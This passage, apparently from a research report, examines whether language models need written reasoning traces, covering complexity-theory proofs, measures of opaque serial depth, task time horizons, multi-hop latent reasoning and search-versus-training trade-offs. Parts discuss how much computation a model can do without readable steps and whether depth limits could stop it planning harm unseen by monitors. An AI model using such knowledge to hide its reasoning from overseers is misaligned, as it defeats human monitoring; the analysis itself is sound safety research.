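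Most computer scientists think no constant-depth method can track the cups, though nobody has proved it. In 1986 Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>, so a constant-depth method for the cups would provide one for every other problem in the class. The proof needs at least five objects, because rearrangements of four or fewer break down into simpler parts that constant-depth circuits can handle.

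Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this problem, using arbitrary rearrangements of five objects instead of single swaps. The models solved it well with a trace, but without one their accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing a number from one to five.

A trace also gives the model more information during training, which could have explained the difference. To check this, Li and colleagues trained models to predict the intermediate results at each position without letting them read those results back. These models did better than those trained on final answers alone, but much worse than models with a trace, especially when they had few layers. Shallow models trained this way did well at moderate lengths on a comparison task, which was to add numbers and keep the remainder after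 division by 7. The theory predicts this contrast between tasks, because constant-depth circuits can solve the addition task.

### What a trace of a given length makes possible

The benefit of a trace depends on how its length grows with the length of the input. The main results for transformers with a fixed number of layers are:

| Length of trace | Example for *n* = 1,000 | Problems the model can solve |
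|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0 tokens | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Any problem that involves tracking a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems in P |

The five cups have 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 internal states could track them by reading the swaps once. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a model can imitate any machine with a fixed number of states by writing a reasoning trace proportional to the input length, *n*. With about *n*² tokens, a model can also decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. The general method is to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with one token for each of its steps.

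In Li and colleagues' construction, the model evaluates a circuit by writing the output of one gate at a time. For each gate, it looks up the two input values, which are either in the original input or among the tokens it has already written, and applies the gate's operation. A circuit with *T* gates therefore takes about *T* tokens, however deep it is. Each value the model writes goes back into its first layer, so it never has to compute a long chain of gates in a single pass through its layers.

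A logarithmic trace doesn't help because there are too few possible traces of that length. Ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 allow 1,024 traces. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal had left open whether logarithmic traces could help slightly, and Li and colleagues ruled this out for the number format they studied.

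Even with a polynomial trace, a model can't solve anything outside P, because a program can simulate each pass in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal remark that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical.

These proofs use idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with text length, just enough to record a position in the text. To show what a trace makes possible, they also assume that the model divides its attention equally among the best-matching tokens, and they slightly change how layers rescale their inputs. The limits on what a model can do hold with or without these last two changes. Li and colleagues allow a different set of parameters for each input length, which no real model has.

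One result from Li and colleagues doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. If the model's numbers have a fixed number of bits and it rounds after every addition, then without a trace it can't even solve every problem in TC<sup>0</sup>. For long enough inputs, it can tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, a task called parity, only if it has a trace.

### How long a trace has to be

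Other proofs set a minimum length for the trace. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, studied models in which each attention head, the part of a layer that fetches information from earlier tokens, reads only the best-matching token. They proved that these models need a trace that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input to compute parity, the median of a list or a middle digit of a product. Finding a route through a network takes a slightly longer trace. None of these proofs relies on a conjecture.

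The proof fixes some of the input bits so that every attention head reads only those bits. If the trace is too short, this also fixes everything the model writes, including its answer. But the correct answer to a parity problem can still change if even one bit is free, so the model must be wrong on some inputs.

A trace can still be shorter than the obvious one. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity problems of up to 500 bits, with traces that gave the running result after each bit. The models also succeeded when the traces included only about every third result, but not when they left out many more. The schoolbook method of multiplying *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, but Amiri and colleagues found a trace whose length grows only as *n* log *n*. Small models trained on it succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 binary digits. A model trained to multiply 12-digit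 numbers without a trace got the first and last digits right but often missed the middle ones, as the theory predicts.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, assume a different bottleneck, a limit on how much information can move from any earlier part of the text to the rest during one pass. Under this limit, the trace must grow in proportion to the input for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, finding two numbers in a list that combine with the last one to give a multiple of some number, and finding a route through a network. But following a chain of pointers, where each entry in a list gives the position of the next, takes at most one token per hop, however long the list is.

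Tomlinson and colleagues then gave these three tasks to GPT-5.2, with inputs of 5 to 101 items. With reasoning off, its accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. The researchers also turned off the separate reasoning trace and asked the model to write out its steps in the answer, using a fixed number of words. On the list and network tasks, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while 200 were enough even for the largest inputs. GPT-5.2 did badly on the counting task in this test because it often refused to count one item at a time or jumped to a wrong total.

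A single majority gate can compare the number of 1s and 0s, so this counting task belongs to TC<sup>0</sup>, and GPT-5.2 can't have failed at it for lack of serial depth. The cause must be something else, such as limited information flow or what the model learned in training. The two sets of proofs also give different results for parity, which Tomlinson and colleagues classify as easy to do in one pass. Minimum lengths of this kind therefore depend heavily on the choice of simplified transformer, and they are weaker evidence about real models than the general argument from depth.

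### Opaque serial depth

The theorems don't give a figure for any particular model. To provide one, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. The paper treats the whole process of answering as one circuit and marks the readable points, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens. For each token, it takes the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes that token from the ones before it. The greatest of these depths is the model's opaque serial depth.

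Each gate in this measure handles at most two numbers, so adding up many numbers takes several levels, unlike in TC<sup>0</sup>. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies four values by weights (1), adds them in pairs (2) and applies the function again (1), for a depth of 4.
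- The output multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. The same method gives 4,490 for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family (1 billion parameters) and 11,662 for the largest (27 billion). These are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally too hard, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the depth of a circuit they know to be correct, and a shallower one may exist. The length of the text makes little difference, accounting for only 120 of the 1B model's 4,490 operations even at the maximum length.

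Writing out its reasoning lets a model perform more operations in sequence, but doesn't increase how many it can perform between one readable token and the next. If the 1B model writes 1,000 tokens, it can chain together up to 4.5 million operations, with at most 4,490 between tokens.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) uses a different counting method, in which a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values. This allows several simple operations to share a gate and gives a bound of 1,954 for the same Gemma model, whose 26 layers contribute 73 to 79 operations each. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they were counted the same way.

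Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (those used for each token), so a model needs about 16 times as many to be twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep the usual balance between model size and training data, depth will double every three to four years. No open model with an ordinary trace had a depth above 17,000. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's measured depth is high mainly because of a repetitive rescaling routine that handles 16 numbers at a time, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a flaw in their measure. Closed models are harder to assess, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

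These findings support the first premise. A single pass has limited depth in practice as well as in theory, and the usual way of scaling up models increases that depth slowly.

### How far a fixed number of layers reaches

The theorems guarantee only that a fixed-depth model will fail at some length, which may be far longer than any input it receives. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how many layers are enough for a given length. Their construction merges steps in pairs, much like the rounds in the cup example, and needs 4 layers per round plus 5 more. They estimate that 32 layers can handle a sequence of 107 steps and 80 layers about 440,000. The construction requires whole rounds, which lowers these limits to 64 and about 262,000. Calculated the same way, the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B would be enough for about four million swaps.

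They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. The longest sequence that the best models could track with at least 95% accuracy doubled with about every five additional layers. According to the line they fitted to the results, 6 layers are enough for about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers for about 310. Doubling the width of the layers helped far less, adding only about seven rearrangements.

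A model with 80 or more layers has enough depth, in principle, to track any series of swaps that someone is likely to give it, which weakens the cup example as an argument about large models. Ordinary training might not produce a model that does this, though.

For some problems, nobody knows how to merge steps in this way. One is computing a circuit's output from a list of its gates, where each gate may depend on the one before. This is among the hardest problems in P, so if circuits of slowly growing depth could solve it, they could solve everything in P. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that logarithmic depth is not enough for such problems unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Another example is squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number. Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut if the divisor is the product of two large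 unknown primes. For problems like these, the depth required appears to grow almost as fast as the number of steps, so a hundred layers would be enough only for short sequences.

Adding more parallel computation doesn't solve the problem either. A developer can make each layer wider or add padding, which means filler tokens that give the model more places to compute. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in the 2025 paper that a model with fixed depth stays within TC<sup>0</sup> even if its width or padding grows polynomially. Padding can still make extra depth more useful. With 32 layers, their construction can tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of 128, but it uses *n*³ padding tokens for a network of *n* points, which is about two million here. Experiments with filler tokens test how much real models benefit from the extra parallel computation.

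Adding depth is also more efficient than writing for some problems. The cups problem and route finding can be solved if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, while a trace of logarithmic length adds nothing beyond TC<sup>0</sup>. People who hold the crutch view can fairly cite this result, since a somewhat deeper model could replace a long trace on these problems. But depth would have to grow much faster to replace long traces for every problem in P.

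### Unproved conjectures and typical cases

The second premise is the least secure. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey from August, reports that essentially all known results put transformers without a trace inside TC<sup>0</sup>, but it describes P only as "believed to be significantly more powerful". If P equals TC<sup>0</sup>, constant depth is enough for every problem in P, and the main argument for traces fails. Few experts expect this, but the argument that traces are necessary still depends on the unproved conjecture that the two classes differ.

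The proofs also concern the worst case, so a model counts as failing if it gets even one input of a given length wrong. Amiri and colleagues leave the average case as an open question. Shortcuts can work very well on typical inputs. In a network with many links, for instance, most pairs of points may be connected, so a model that always answers "connected" would usually be right. A model can't guess this way in cup swapping, because every swap changes the final order.

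It is also unclear how many problems that people call hard require great serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues equate "hard tasks" with tasks that benefit from a lot of serial computation. But a question about an obscure fact can be hard without requiring a long chain of steps, and no theorem gives the serial depth of an Olympiad problem. The depth required may also vary between tasks within mathematics. Someone who already has a written proof can check its lines in any order, or all at once with enough helpers. Finding the proof probably takes more steps in sequence, since people often don't know what to try next until an earlier attempt has failed.

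Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objects to drawing strong conclusions from a limit on depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post about OpenAI's model, quotes him as saying that he has asked experts on circuit complexity about this kind of argument, and they agree that a depth limit is informative only if it is "very low". Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The post interprets this as hundreds of layers, since current models already perform more than a hundred operations in sequence.

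The cup example shows why he may be right. Twenty rounds of merging are enough for a million swaps, so a circuit with hundreds of layers can do a lot. None of the theorems above rules out any particular practical task at a depth of several thousand operations. This is a serious problem for using a depth figure to guarantee that a model can't plan something harmful without writing it down. It matters less for comparing models, or for the claim that one pass can't do sufficiently long sequential computations.

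### Steps without words

The proofs require only that the result of one pass reach the first layer of the next, so the trace can use any symbols that carry that result and need not be in English. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the trace is a string of 0s and 1s, one for each gate. Merrill and Sabharwal's traces record the moves of a Turing machine.

The result doesn't have to be a symbol either. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) gives a proof that looped transformers, which send their internal state through the same layers repeatedly, can do any deterministic computation that a trace can, with the same number of repetitions. By Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure, a model that fed its internal numbers back 1,000 times without producing readable tokens would have about 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single pass. It would still work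 step by step, but nobody could read the steps.

The argument therefore supports a need for sequential steps if the conjectures are true and the problems are large enough, but it doesn't show that the steps must be words.

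## What models can answer without writing anything down

The depth of a single pass limits what a model can do without writing, but current models may be far below that limit. People who expect larger models to stop needing written reasoning are predicting how much a single pass will be able to do. Researchers have begun to measure how much it can do now by how long a person would need for the same work.

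### Task length as a measure of difficulty

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert takes, not the time the model takes. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is roughly

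*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b* log *t*)</sup>),

where *a* reflects the model's general ability and *b* how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of *t* at which *a* = *b* log *t*, which makes the chance exactly one half.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

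METR does not count a job as long if it splits into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task for METR is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. The argument from serial depth predicts trouble on long tasks of this kind.

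### Three and a half minutes

In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied the measure to models that had to answer immediately, without writing any steps, in the post *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). He used fairly easy mathematics competition problems. He had no record of how long people take to solve them, so he asked Claude Opus 4.5, with its reasoning on, to estimate the time a typical AIME participant would need. By these estimates, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes when it answered immediately, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every nine months.

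The estimated human times are the main weakness, as Greenblatt acknowledged. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error that large in Opus 4.5's time estimates would put its single-pass horizon between 1.5 and 8 minutes but would not change the doubling time. The doubling time would change if the estimates were off by a larger factor for hard problems than for easy ones. ErnestScribbler similarly worries that stronger people may have attempted METR's harder tasks.

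Models have much longer horizons when they can reason in writing. METR estimated about five hours for the same Opus 4.5, 86 times its horizon without written reasoning (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the estimate was about 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few tasks that long. METR later labeled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

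The title of METR's latest update, published in November 2026, describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information's account of the results, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

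The gap between minutes and days overstates what writing contributes. METR's models work as agents that can run programs and correct their mistakes, while Greenblatt's had to answer competition problems from the question alone. The human times are also for different groups, professionals in METR's case and students in Greenblatt's. And a single-pass horizon makes sense only for tasks with short answers, which excludes many long tasks. If eight hours' work produces a two-thousand-line program, a model has to write all two thousand lines to deliver it, and each line can draw on the ones before.

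### Extending the line to a working day

If the nine-month doubling continues, going from 3.5-minute tasks to eight-hour tasks will take about 7.1 doublings, or 64 months. A model would then reach eight-hour tasks in early 2031, but succeed at only about half of them. Redwood Research's separate study of unwritten reasoning implies a slower rate, roughly one doubling a year, which moves the date to about 2033.

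One reason to expect the line to flatten is that models' serial depth is growing slowly. Sheffield and colleagues estimated that it doubles every three to four years on current trends, so it would grow about threefold by 2031. Most of the 137-fold increase in task length would therefore have to come from better recall, better shortcuts and more work done in parallel. Those improvements may be enough for problems whose steps a model can merge, but they will not be enough for problems that take a person eight hours because each step depends on the last.

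Each doubling of human time may not add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks were not single-pass mathematics problems, for which the flat stretch may lie elsewhere or not exist. But if the pattern carries over, the next three or so doublings for single-pass answers will be easier than the ones after them.

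The trend could also speed up. Developers have had little reason to train a leading model to solve long problems in one pass, and one that tried might beat the trend. New architectures could also add far more depth than extra layers do, and that possibility led Sheffield and colleagues to propose that companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. Similar trends have sped up before. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon with written reasoning would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, which already allowed for some acceleration. By early March she considered that forecast much too conservative, and the reported horizon of a work week is well above it.

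A forecast that extends seven doublings from one set of easy problems shouldn't carry much weight. As a rough estimate, though, the measured rates imply that growth alone would take years rather than months to replace written reasoning on a day's work.

### Combining remembered facts

Competition problems mix several skills, so it is hard to tell why a model fails them when it can't write out its reasoning. A simpler test is a question that requires recalling two facts in sequence, which researchers call a two-hop question. Greenblatt uses the example "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Either fact is easy to recall, but the model can't look up the element until it has the age.

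Good scores on such questions can be misleading, because a model may have seen the two facts together in training or may guess a common answer. Balesni and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language is Python, a model might name the creator of that person's favourite language.

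The mixed result suggests that how a model learned a fact affects whether it can use that fact in the middle of a pass. Results from invented facts added in a short round of extra training may not apply to facts that appeared many times in the model's original training. Greenblatt's later post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, therefore used questions that combine real facts in ways unlikely to appear in any text. One question was who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The questions had many possible answers, so always guessing the most common one would score less than 5%.

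Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46% of two-hop questions and 18% of three-hop questions. In one of several experiments with meaningless tokens, adding a count from 1 to 300 after the question raised these scores to 60% and 34%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of all the questions right.

Growth has clearly helped, but unevenly, as Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Gemini's result is less certain than the others because Google provides no way to turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt began the model's reply for it, allowed at most 20 tokens, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. He estimated a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

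Models do much better when the facts they have to recall don't depend on one another. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that, without writing anything down, future models would still struggle to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0%. When Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. A model can name an element from its atomic number almost perfectly when that is the whole question, but here it has to work out the sum first.

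Opus 4.5 did far better when it didn't have to recall the facts. When the prompt included the relevant tables, and repeated both the tables and the question, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of four-hop questions. So it can follow a chain of that length in one pass. A plausible explanation is that models retrieve stored facts in particular layers. If the model retrieves the age of 86 above the layers that hold the periodic table, it can't use those layers again in that pass. Once it writes "86", the number enters at the bottom layer and can reach them.

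These questions join unrelated facts, but Greenblatt expects the information a model needs in practice to be more closely related. Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% when he used only better-known facts, so the scores probably understate what models can do with familiar material.

### How far ahead a model plans

Some evidence suggests that models may have the answer before they write the steps. Earlier studies found that a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token, contain information about the final answer from the start of its written reasoning. If the hidden states already contain the answer, the written steps might only restate it.

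Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on 12 kinds of task. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model, which they had trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning to give it the best chance of planning ahead. They recorded each model's hidden states at every token of its traces and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the final answer from those states.

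One task was to decide whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The models could see the whole sequence before they wrote anything, so they could in principle have worked out the answer at the start. The probe's average confidence in the right answer for the specially trained model, as its trace counted the last digits, was:

| Point in the trace | Probability given to the right answer |
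|---|---|
| After the fourth-last digit | 49% |
| After the third-last digit | 51% |
| After the second-last digit | 51% |
| After the last digit | 97% |

The two possible answers are equally likely, and the probe did no better than chance until the count was complete. Qwen3-32B showed the same jump. On a task about whether two points in a network are connected, the answer appeared only after the trace had followed a complete path or loop.

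On questions about general knowledge and common sense, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the trace. But it was less accurate than the model answering without a trace, and far less accurate than the model answering with one. Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a vague impression of the answer that does not come from a plan worked out in advance. The probes were also poor at predicting how long a trace would be, except on tasks where its length follows the length of the question.

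These results don't prove that the answer was absent, because a probe can miss information stored in a form it can't read. A model that is about to write a trace also has little need to compute the answer early. The study therefore measures what models do when they can write, which may be less than what they could do if they had to answer directly. Direct answers provide a check on this, and they were also close to chance on the digit and network tasks. Some theoretical models of transformers can count odd and even digits in one pass, so the failure on that task may come from what the tested models learned rather than from a limit on depth.

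Xu and colleagues also stopped the trace when the probe was confident within the first five tokens, and had the model answer directly. Qwen3-32B could skip its trace on 16.2% of the common-sense questions and 12.4% of MMLU, but never on the digit task. The average across the 12 tasks was 2.8%, and accuracy over all the tasks fell by 0.03 points.

### The moving threshold

Even if growth continues until models can solve every task on today's benchmarks in a single pass, they could still need written reasoning for the hardest work of that time. A model that writes can run its single pass thousands of times, with each result available to the next. A more powerful pass therefore lets the model solve harder tasks both with and without writing.

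Language models have become better at arithmetic without written steps. In 2021 the models that Nye and colleagues trained could not add nine-digit numbers without a scratchpad, while a large model today gets most four-digit products right when it has to answer immediately. Over the same period, models that write out their reasoning have progressed from school arithmetic to the unit distance problem.

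Growth alone will make written reasoning obsolete at the frontier only if the single-pass horizon starts growing faster than the horizon with writing, and so far it has grown more slowly. If the single-pass horizon doubles every nine months and the horizon with writing doubles every six, which is slightly faster than the trend Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025, the ratio between them doubles every 18 months (1/6 − 1/9 = 1/18). If the horizon with writing instead doubles every 3.6 months, METR's more recent figure, the ratio doubles every six. Even with the six-month doubling time, by the time a single pass could handle an eight-hour task, the horizon with writing would have grown from five hours to about 8,000, or four years of full-time work. Either trend may end before then, and the two sets of tasks are too different for the ratio itself to mean much.

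A weakness of the argument is that it would apply to almost any aid. A person can always do longer sums with paper than without it, but that doesn't make paper necessary for the sums that come up in daily life. A believer in the crutch view can reply that written reasoning need only become unnecessary for the tasks people care about, many of which don't get harder from year to year. People will still want a letter summarised, a symptom explained or a bill checked, and if a model comes to handle such requests reliably in a single pass, it won't matter to them that it could do something harder with a trace.

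That reply is sound for a fixed list of tasks, and it is the version of the crutch view most compatible with the evidence here. It is less convincing for work in general, because people ask more of models as models improve. Even with writing, models still can't reliably do a good deal of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. An extrapolation for September 2026 put the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for real work inside the company. The 26.7 hours was reconstructed from another index, not measured by METR, and real assignments are messier than test problems. Still, if models that write at length can be trusted with only minutes of such work,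 models that don't write at all won't soon be able to do the tasks people care about.

Even if a large model could solve a hard problem immediately, developers might still choose a smaller one that writes out its steps, because it may cost less to run.

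## Thinking longer versus training a larger model

A large model that answers briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length may get the same score. Which is cheaper depends partly on how much larger the first model must be, because a developer can use computation once, in training, or every time the model answers. Researchers first measured this tradeoff in board games, where a program can play with or without searching ahead.

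### Search and training in board games

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 Go program, combined a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search explores promising lines of play, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and spends more computation on the moves that turn out well. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the network without search, having it play its most probable move.

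AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move, while its network without search was rated 3,055. A 200-point lead on this scale means a 75% chance of winning, or odds of 3 to 1, so a gap of 2,130 points implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1. But two years of progress had made the network alone almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, rated 3,144, which had used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

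*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training compute trades off against inference compute in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and had them search between 1 and 512 positions before each move. On the 9×9 board, a model trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the inference compute. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

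Suppose a player takes 1 million units of computation to train and uses 225 units per move. At Jones's rate, these players would be equally strong:

| Training compute | Inference compute per move | Moves needed to repay the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 225 | – |
| 10 million | 15 | About 43,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | About 6.4 million |

Increasing training from 1 million to 10 million units uses 9 million more units but saves 210 per move, so it reduces the total after about 43,000 moves. Increasing it from 10 million to 100 million saves only another 14 per move. Whether search is worth replacing therefore depends on how much the program will play. Jones was surprised that gaining strength through search did not take far less compute than gaining it through training. He attributes whatever advantage search has to the fact that it deals only with the position on the board,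 while training has to prepare for every position that might come up.

Hex on a 9×9 board is also a small problem. Jones's program could learn to play it almost perfectly in about three hours on one graphics card, which leaves little room for search to improve its play. The training needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column.

Chess is a harder test. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play chess without search. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates took 50 milliseconds each, or 8,864 days on a single processor. The transformer learned to predict these estimates. It scores each legal move in a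 separate pass and plays the highest-scoring one.

The transformer reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, against people in fast online games. Memorising positions can't explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches positions the model has never seen. Its rating against other programs online was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people resign lost games that a program would keep playing.

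They also held a tournament that included two programs trained by self-play, AlphaZero (AlphaGo Zero's successor) and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. Some of the results were:

| Player | Searches during play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, network only | No | 1992 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, network only | No | 2418 |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 |
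| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 |

Leela's network played almost as well without search as AlphaZero did with it. Search still added 440 points to Leela, nearly as much as the 478 it added to AlphaZero's weaker network. The transformer remained 412 points below the version of Stockfish it was trained to imitate. Larger models and more data helped, but Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether increasing them further would close the gap. Adding layers while keeping the total number of parameters fixed stopped helping at about 16 layers.

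The transformer also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. Several moves might all have a predicted chance of winning near 100%, and it could keep switching between plans without ever giving checkmate. The researchers fixed this by having Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so their otherwise search-free player relied on search there.

All these networks learned from search. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to match the moves its own search selected, which made the next round of search stronger. Jones's models searched 64 positions per move during training, and the chess transformer learned from Stockfish. A network can therefore learn much of what search finds and then play well without it, but these experiments don't show that it could have become as strong if its training hadn't relied on search. By analogy, a language model that answers hard questions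 immediately might have gained that ability from written reasoning in its training.

Chess is also easier to learn this way than general reasoning. Every position fits in 77 tokens, and a strong chess engine can label billions of them automatically. A language model has to answer questions on any subject, and often no program can provide the right answers.

### What a trace is worth in training

For language models, researchers can ask how much extra training an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. Epoch AI, a research group, calls this the compute-equivalent gain. The method has four steps:

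1. Collect the benchmark scores and training compute of several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT models.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the training compute.
3. Find the amount of training compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide it by the training compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model probably came from.

GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Developers usually increase model size and training data at about the same rate, so that version of GPT-4o would be roughly three times as large and trained on three times as much text. Epoch AI thinks o1 took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o.

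A model three times as large is well within reach, and it might even be cheaper to use than one that writes a reasoning trace. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's Claude models allow a rough comparison. The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its trace on was equivalent to around ten times the training compute, though the plausible range runs from 1 to 100 times. Even without a trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the trace multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. A model with ten times the training compute would be about three times as large, so each token would cost about three times as much, but it would write far fewer of them. With enough users to spread the training cost across, it would be cheaper on these benchmarks.

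The estimate has several weaknesses. Few models have both published scores and known training compute, and some may have been trained on the test questions. Nobody outside the companies knows for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model was built on. Other training improvements between models distort the curve, which Epoch AI thinks could make the gain from reasoning look too small. The largest gains also correspond to training runs that would need more text than exists. And the method lets the ordinary model write out steps, so the ninefold figure measures the gain from a long, trained trace compared with whatever steps GPT-4o wrote in its answers.

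The gain also depends on the benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a limit of 64,000 tokens, it was four times as large on a mock version of the AIME as on GPQA Diamond. On about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, reasoning models were no better. These included tests of guessing where a photograph was taken and of writing fiction.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

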